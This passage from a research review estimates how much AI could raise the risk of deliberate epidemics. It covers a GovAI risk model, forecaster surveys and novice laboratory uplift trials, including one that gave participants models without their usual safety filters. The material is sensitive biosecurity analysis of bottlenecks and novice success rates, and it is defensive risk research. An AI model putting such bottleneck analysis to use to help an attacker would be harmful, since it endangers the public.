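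They are less confident about severity because AI can improve a plan without removing the physical obstacles to carrying it out. Their example of skills that spread is Mexican cartels' use of drones. Cartel drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They say that such cases have so far involved the spread of human skill rather than AI. The growth began before the reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine for drone training, so the training can't explain most of it.

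Their judgements cover the direction of each change but not its size. A "highly likely" increase in success could still be tiny, while a less likely increase in severity could account for most of the added risk. They also assume that terrorists gain access to sufficiently capable AI, without forecasting when. All three routes depend on this assumption, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

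Both models reduce severity to a single factor, so neither gives a separate probability for attacks of each size. If that factor is an average, lowering the exponent from 2.4 to 2.2 multiplies expected harm by at most 1.7, and the one-in-a-million weapon multiplies it by 1.25. Doubling the number of attempts multiplies it by 2, so it looks like the worst of the three changes even though it adds the fewest million-death attacks. A model could avoid this misranking by estimating attempts and success rates separately for each level of severity, such as attacks meant to kill at least 1,000 people or at least a million.

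## The GovAI estimate of epidemic attacks by lone attackers

Righetti's study for GovAI estimates attempts and success separately for one kind of catastrophe, an epidemic that a lone attacker starts on purpose. The attacker can be one to five people, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them. An epidemic here means a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, so there is no record to fit a curve to. Righetti multiplies six estimates instead:

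deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

### The six factors

The people with the means fall into three groups: about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. Righetti starts from American graduation figures, discounts older graduates whose skills may have faded, removes people who could not afford the equipment and scales the result up to the world. The size of these groups is one of the two best-documented factors in the estimate, along with the severity of natural epidemics.

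Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. The central estimates are 20% for the biologists, 1% for science graduates and 0.1% for everyone else. They are low partly because they include the many people who start but soon give up. In the 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters, the median estimate for a science graduate was 0.8% after three months of work and 7% after twelve. Experts disagree most about people with training. An earlier panel of 12 put the chance for highly skilled individuals at 55–75%, while the survey implies about 11% for biologists with doctorates.

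Operational success is the share of those people who could also get the materials, avoid detection and release the virus. Righetti's main tables use 67% for the biologists and 26% for the other two groups. (A label in those tables describes these as the shares who would be caught or stopped, but Righetti uses them as success rates.)

Intent is the share of people who would make a serious attempt in a given year. The model uses 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else.

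The fifth factor is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%. Righetti gets this figure by multiplying three guesses and rounding up: a 40% chance that any known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that is, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

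### With AI help

Righetti then supposes that AI has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

Righetti's scenario also doubles the laboratory success of biologists with doctorates and raises that of everyone else tenfold. Righetti doubles intent in both non-expert groups, reasoning that more people will try something that is likely to work. The graduates who need AI will be less capable than the 1% who can succeed without it, but Righetti assumes that AI's planning advice roughly makes up the difference, so operational success stays the same.

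In the table, an arrow marks each value that changes with AI. The values in the rows for people able to do it and for attacks are products of Righetti's central values.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
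| People able to do it | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Intent per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

Together the three groups would carry out about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 57 with it. If one in five attacks starts an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%.

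Righetti's own results come from 100,000 simulations, each drawing every input at random from its range. The median yearly chance rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02–1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15–12.75%). Expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000).

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, which were somewhat lower. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%), and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000). On GovAI's web page, the author, Righetti, puts the increase at 12,000 deaths a year, about twice what the reviewers' medians imply.

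The agreement between Righetti and the reviewers is weaker support than it would be if the reviewers had made their estimates independently. They read a draft with Righetti's numbers before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Even so, some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same input did not overlap.

### Medians and averages

Righetti's headline figures are hard to reproduce from the inputs. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti gives 2,000. The median attack rates for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, but Righetti gives the combined median as 1%.

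The first gap arises because 2.5 million is close to an average and 2,000 is a median. A log-normal curve with 90% of its values between 100,000 and 10 million has a median of 1 million and an average of 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500 deaths, which is much closer to Righetti's result.

The second gap arises because the medians of skewed quantities don't sum to the median of their total. Suppose each of three groups has a 60% chance of producing one attack and a 40% chance of producing ten. Each group's median is one, so the medians sum to three. But there is a 78% chance that at least one group produces ten attacks, and the median total is 12.

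The average over all the uncertain inputs matters more for expected harm than the median, and it is much higher. A log-normal curve with Righetti's 90% interval for deaths has an average of about 9,000 a year without AI and 80,000 with it. By these averages, AI adds about 70,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000. Most of them come from unlikely cases where many people intend to attack, the virus spreads easily and the epidemic is severe.

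Righetti concludes from the median of 2,000 that the present risk is well below other public health priorities. The average would support this conclusion less strongly, but the average depends on the upper ends of ranges that Righetti set largely by judgement.

### Why non-experts account for most of the increase

Without AI, biologists with doctorates would carry out about three-quarters of the attacks, although they make up fewer than one in 1,000 people in the model. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth. The two non-expert groups account for 88% of the added attacks.

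Experts are few, and a fifth of them can already succeed, so help with laboratory work could raise their success rate at most fivefold. Nearly all of the 220 million non-experts fail. A gain of ten percentage points in each group's success rate would make 2 million more science graduates capable of the laboratory work, compared with 15,000 more biologists.

The trial result accounts for about a third of the sevenfold increase. If only the graduates' laboratory success rose, from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would go from 0.16% to 0.47%. Adding the laboratory gains for the other two groups brings it to 0.69%, and doubling non-experts' intent brings it to 1.1%. The other two-thirds comes from Righetti's judgement about what else would change if AI were that good.

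Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, reached a similar conclusion with a more abstract model. They describe a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak actors are far more numerous because power follows a power law. In the model, if an attack happens, it usually comes from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

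A made-up case shows why. One powerful actor succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak actors each succeed 30% of the time. With ten steps, the powerful actor has a 35% chance of completing the chain, while the weak actors together complete it 0.06 times on average. With five steps, the powerful actor's chance rises to 59%, and the weak actors' average rises to 24.

AI that makes some steps almost certain to succeed has much the same effect as removing them. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. If AI helps with every step except the hardest, the weak actors may gain very little. Righetti avoids this problem by assuming a trial that requires people to complete the whole laboratory procedure.

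### Varying intent and escalation

Intent and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic are the least certain inputs. The table shows the product of Righetti's central values with one of them changed.

| Change to the central values | Yearly chance without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| Intent ten times lower in every group | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7-fold |
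| Intent ten times higher in every group | 1.6% | 11% | 7-fold |
| 2% of releases become epidemics | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7-fold |
| Every release becomes an epidemic | 0.8% | 5.7% | 7-fold |
| Intent ten times lower among biologists only | 0.05% | 0.9% | 17-fold |
| Intent ten times higher among biologists only | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.7-fold |
| Non-experts' intent at 0.001 per million | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3-fold |

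With AI, the yearly chance of an attack is about one in 900 if intent is ten times lower, and about one in nine if it is ten times higher. In both cases, AI still increases the chance sevenfold, as long as intent changes by the same factor in every group.

The estimated effect of AI depends on how experts' intent to attack compares with everyone else's. If experts are much more likely to attack than Righetti assumes, most of the danger already exists and AI multiplies it less. Several reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, while two argued the opposite.

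The last row uses the lower figure from Righetti's appendix, which would reduce AI's addition to the yearly chance from almost a full percentage point to 0.16 points. The gap between the appendix and the main model therefore matters more than most of the reviewers' disagreements.

In a smaller inconsistency, Righetti settles on a 50% chance of operational success for science graduates in the text, but uses 26% in the main tables and 33% in the summary table. With 50% for both non-expert groups, the yearly chance with AI would be about 2%.

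The probability of escalation can't be ten times higher than 20%, but it could easily be ten times lower. One reviewer pointed out that accidental releases have usually spread very little. Righetti's interval of 10–40% looks too narrow, given that forecasters' answers on whether a suitable virus was already known formed two separate clusters. Some forecasters had apparently misread the question. Righetti relied mainly on private conversations with experts and left out details that could help an attacker. The secrecy is justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking one of the most important numbers in the model.

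### How deadly the epidemic might be

There have been no deliberate epidemics to study, so Righetti uses natural ones. The main source is Marani and colleagues' analysis of epidemics since 1600, which found a power-law tail. The average toll was 1 million to 4.5 million deaths in most of the estimates Righetti compared. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million, so a few enormous events account for most of the average.

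Righetti gave the reviewers reference probabilities that show how heavy this tail is. The yearly chance was 5% for a pandemic the size of the 2009 swine flu (about 100,000 deaths) and 1% for one the size of COVID-19 (30 million deaths), so a pandemic 300 times as deadly was only a fifth as likely.

A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 1.3. Tolls at least ten times larger would be about half as common, whereas for terrorist attacks they are 1/25 as common. The exponent is also lower than the 1.5 that Clauset found for wars between states. Contagion is a plausible reason for the low exponent.

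With an exponent below 2, the average death toll depends almost entirely on where the tail ends. If epidemics start at 10,000 deaths and none can kill more than 10 million people, the average is about 650,000. It rises to 3.2 million if the limit is 100 million, and to 16 million if the limit is 1 billion. The curve is crude because it is based on only two points. The highest figure is doubtful because Righetti assumes that epidemics become rare more quickly above about a million deaths.

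The choice of curve matters most for the worst outcomes. A log-normal with Righetti's range gives an epidemic about a one in 2,000 chance of killing at least 100 million people, while an unbroken power law with an exponent of 1.3 gives a one in 13 chance. The forecasters in the 2025 survey, especially the experts, thought deaths on that scale were much less likely than the natural record implies.

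A deliberate epidemic could also be more or less deadly than natural ones. Attackers might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest, but they would at least avoid the mildest. One reviewer expected biologists with doctorates to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates, whereas Righetti assumes the same death toll for every group. If epidemics started by non-experts were even 100 times less deadly, AI would double expected deaths instead of multiplying them by seven, and nearly all of the increase would come from the experts.

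AI might also raise severity directly by helping attackers find a more dangerous virus. In a scenario that adds this help, Righetti raises the assumed deaths per epidemic to 10 million and the chance of escalation to 30%. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but median expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. The expert reviewers' median was 68,000.

### From trial results to outbreak risk

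*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute survey that Righetti drew on, asked participants directly how AI would change the risk. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This is higher than Righetti's 0.15% despite the higher death threshold, probably because it also covers laboratory accidents, states and organised groups.

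The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a case in which AI let half of all non-experts make a virus, and gave a median estimate of 1.25%. This was slightly lower than their estimate for a high test score, although that result would be much less alarming. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the similar estimates suggest that the experts did not distinguish finely between kinds of evidence. With stronger safeguards on AI models and a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, the median fell back to 0.4%.

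In a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a laboratory trial with novices. Before learning the result, the median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. AI had by then matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, and the earlier experts' answers implied an estimate nearer 1.5% in that case. The surveys used different groups and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the comparison suggests that people may not raise their estimates as much as others predicted once a test result arrives.

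The trial found no significant benefit from AI. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates of outbreak risk given possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks, five times the 5% success rate of those with only the internet, the median estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

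These answers fit a simple pattern in which about 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices, and each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points. A fivefold uplift only doubles the total because novices account for a third of the risk before the uplift.

Righetti's model gives a similar relationship between laboratory success and epidemic risk. If AI multiplied the laboratory success of both non-expert groups by five and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would double. The forecasters and Righetti drew on the same small body of evidence, so their agreement is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation. The trial's core tasks also cover only part of what an attacker would have to do.

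| Estimate | Event | Without added AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Lone attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25–1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold trial uplift | Any human cause, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

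### Whether to quantify the risk

Some researchers think such numbers do more harm than good. Brown and Cox, in a paper that Righetti cites, object to applying engineering methods to terrorism because terrorists, unlike equipment, can study safety reports for weaknesses and change their plans. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on what the defenders do.

Critics can also point to the record of earlier estimates. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Experts in a 2005 survey put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chemical attacks in 2007 would count under a broad definition, but they were far less severe than the catastrophe such a forecast brings to mind.

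The epidemic estimates also can't be checked against history, because thirty years without a lone attacker starting an epidemic would be 96% likely if the yearly chance were 0.15%, and 66% likely even if it were 1.4%, the top of Righetti's interval. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that predates these estimates, describes existing studies as early-stage and often speculative, with limited methods and transparency.

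Breaking an event into many stages can also make it seem less likely than it is. People may treat the stages as independent, as in the calculation with 14 laboratory steps, or hesitate to call any one stage nearly certain. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate as well as the separate factors, so that they could depart from the model. This helps, but several reviewers still found it hard to separate operational success from laboratory success.

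Righetti defends the estimate on the grounds that governments and AI companies have to decide on safeguards anyway, and that an explicit model shows where people disagree. The estimate's sensitivity to non-experts' intent supports the second point. Two people could argue about whether AI makes bioterrorism easier without noticing that they mainly disagree about how many science graduates would ever try it. The literature Righetti reviews recommends simple models, a range of expert opinion and a written account of the threat beside the numbers. Used this way, the estimate is good evidence about which inputs matter, but not about whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%.

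Another criticism is that the model covers too little. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies and researchers focus too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Nelson also co-wrote the 2020 risk chain, in which powerful actors are the most likely culprits when an attack takes many steps. Righetti accepts that the estimate is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

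Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation*, arguing that nobody can list all the catastrophes AI might cause, and that a probability means little when the set of possible events is unknown. Analysts also tend to assume that the worst event in the record is the worst that can happen.

They propose to keep estimating, but from a longer list of possible disasters. One team would write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and separate insurance underwriters would judge how likely and how costly each one is. Repeating the process adds events that nobody had imagined before, and in their mathematical model this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. It could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vivid scenario may look much less likely once an underwriter has to price it.

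Carpenter and colleagues point to an existing American exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological attack on a city. But those insurers assume the attack happens and estimate only the damage. For an epidemic started by a lone attacker, the number of people who would try is harder to estimate than the damage, and underwriters have no more past cases to learn from than Righetti did.

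## The 2025 laboratory trial and what later studies made of it

Righetti's scenario starts from an imagined trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by ten percentage points. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a real trial of this kind, with Righetti as one of its two senior authors. It is the largest public experiment on whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory biology. On the main measure, participants with AI did no better than those without it.

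### Design of the trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so many knew more biology than the average person. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

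The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The organisers blocked email and messaging, banned homework, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before randomly assigning them to groups. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

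Three core tasks represented the main laboratory steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. They also had a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and an extension task, measuring RNA. Completion meant meeting a set standard on all three core tasks within the eight weeks, with unlimited attempts. The organisers lowered the standard for producing the virus after the sessions ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

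A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one procedure, and the organisers paid them by the hour. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask other people for help.

### Completion and partial progress

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

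The results for single tasks were a little better for AI, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
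| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference met the cutoff (P = 0.025). This second result is weak evidence because the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one test could easily come out positive by luck.

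Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they failed. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) The step results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a model that compares how far each person progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

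Because so few people completed the sequence, the researchers later fitted a model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, so AI may have made no difference or may have reduced the chance of success. The estimate for the core sequence is above 1, even though the AI group completed it slightly less often, because the model also includes the single tasks where that group did better.

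The trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Its planners had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the sequence, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. If AI had nearly doubled that rate, to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

The trial is more informative about the large effect in Righetti's scenario. A standard 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about ten percentage points lower with AI to seven points higher, so a ten-point gain from mid-2025 models is unlikely, at least on these tasks and in eight weeks.

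### Wrong advice and poor technique

One explanation for the weak result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

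Many participants also used AI in a limited way. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, which is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. However, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, looks more closely at the task of assembling DNA. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the choice of materials and method, which takes reasoning but no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with it.

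Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had also requested wrong materials. The notebooks show that only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of them used the wrong method. The other 29 began the hands-on step with materials and a method that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

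By the original count, about 21% of people with the right materials (12 of 56) appeared able to do the handwork. By the new count, the rate is 41% (12 of 29). The true rate for the whole group could be lower, because people who chose badly may also have had worse technique. But 31 of the 60 people who requested materials could not have succeeded in their last attempt, however good their technique was.

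Lack of skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice failed. Another 17 people never requested materials. These counts cover only the people with AI, so they don't show whether AI led people to worse choices than they would have made without it. The internet group had a slightly higher success rate at this task, which suggests the models' advice was not much of an advantage.

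### What newer models could change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. That matters for beginners, who often don't know which details to include.

A rough calculation suggests that better advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes in the AI group. If a newer model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. If completion of the whole core sequence had risen in proportion, it would have been about 11% instead of 5%.

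This calculation generously assumes that the people who chose badly were as good with their hands as the others, and that everyone would have followed the better advice. But it leaves out any improvement from better advice on the other tasks, such as producing the virus, which more than four-fifths of the AI group failed to do.

The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to expect more uplift from current models than from those of mid-2025, but it doesn't measure that uplift. Researchers can check a new model's answer to an old question, but a beginner has to think of the question, give the model the right information, notice when the advice isn't working and do the work. Fixing one common error may also mean only that more people fail at the next step.

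Only another trial could settle this. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more encouraging result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

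On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least that favourable to AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the group without AI, but also states that only one more person succeeded the second time, which would make two.

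Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't measure what beginners can do alone. The pilot is more useful for showing what people struggled with. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. People also found it distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model largely avoided such errors, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

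### Larger gains on paper

AI has helped novices much more with tasks they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions and coding tasks. The novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. The study compared those who could use several mid-2025 models with those who had only the internet.

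Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so those with AI were between three and four times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who had only the internet.

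On many of these tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, experts scored 33%, and novices with AI scored 25%. Novices would often have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice, so results from computer tasks probably overstate how much AI helps with physical work.

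AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long exercise in designing a virology experiment. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI added little because they had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject. The comparison was also flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

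The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a large benefit from AI on a similar writing task. People without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

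UK AISI also reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for either finding. The second could mean that determined people both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between using the model more and succeeding.

Two studies from 2024 found much smaller effects, even on written tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI tested 100 people and found a mild benefit that was not statistically significant, while RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both studies used models now several generations old, so they are mainly useful as history. The review concludes from the newer results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis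 than for physical laboratory work.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives their median predictions for completion of the three core tasks, along with the rates the trial's planners had assumed.

| Who | Internet only | Internet and AI |
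|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 19% | 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so part of the difference between them may be due to chance.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI, perhaps having forgotten how hard laboratory work was to learn. But their medians imply that AI would make completion 1.3 times as likely, which is almost exactly the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would make it twice as likely.

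Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists at troubleshooting questions. The forecasters here instead overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the laboratory.

After learning the results, the forecasters also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% completion in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the November reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a larger improvement. Half of the forecasters predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, so most of them seem to have stayed close to the result they had just seen.

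### Lessons from running the trial

Righetti drew five lessons from the trial in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One is that such trials are too slow for commercial schedules. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster tests of each model are reliable. This approach would work only if a company can still tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model.

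Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing additional models in the same trial would be fairly cheap.

Righetti also warns that other threats will be harder to study, especially AI that helps teams of experts do something new. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and there is no fixed standard for success when nobody has done the task before. Another lesson is that a trial might underestimate a model if participants haven't yet learned to use it well or if better tools built around it appear months later. The last lesson is that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months.

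Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that large trials designed for statistical significance are the right approach. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers should instead record in detail where people get stuck and what the AI told them. Active Site's trial gives some support to both sides. The notebooks and conversations revealed wrong advice that could not be seen in the overall success rates. But without a comparison group, the same records might have made AI look quite useful, since people with AI completed many of the early steps.

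The Los Alamos study also had little room to show an improvement, because people without AI mostly managed the task, at least with help from experts. Active Site had the opposite problem, with tasks so hard that only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence.

### Average novices and rare capable ones

The trial is fairly good evidence that, for a typical beginner with limited time, mid-2025 models did not make the difference between failing and succeeding at this kind of work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case, partly because AI and people's skill in using it keep improving.

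The average also doesn't show the large differences between participants. Active Site's percentages imply that about 26 participants assembled DNA and about 23 produced the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, about four people would have managed both. Nine did, so some participants were better or more persistent than others.

The trial can't show whether AI helps such people more than it helps the rest. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect varied with reasoning ability or prior biology experience, but they could check this only for growing cells, which most participants managed anyway. Too few participants succeeded at the harder tasks to allow a comparison.

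The trial could also have missed a rare effect. If AI turned one novice in 50 into someone who could reliably do the work, a group of 77 would still have a 21% chance of containing no such person. Active Site also tested no experts, and *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to average novices.

Volunteers are also a poor model of how long attackers persist. About 84% of the participants attended nearly every session for eight weeks, while Righetti estimates that only about a third of people who start a serious attempt are still trying after three months. The volunteers had wages and a bonus as incentives to continue, so the trial provides little evidence on whether AI would stop a discouraged attacker from quitting.

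Whether AI helps everyone a little or a few people a lot matters most when an attack has several difficult stages. In one hypothetical case, AI gives every novice an 8% chance of success at each stage. In another, it makes 2% of novices succeed at every stage and leaves the others with a 6% chance at each. A trial of a single stage would show a success rate of about 8% in both cases. With three such stages, about one novice in 2,000 would succeed in the first case and one in 50 in the second.

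## Company uplift tests in 2026 and what they would need to measure

AI companies test whether their models can help with weapons before release and publish the results in reports called system cards. The results determine which safeguards a model gets. Most of the tests measure how well the AI answers questions, or how good a plan a few specialists can write with it. They don't measure how often an attacker would succeed or how many people would die.

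### What triggers safeguards

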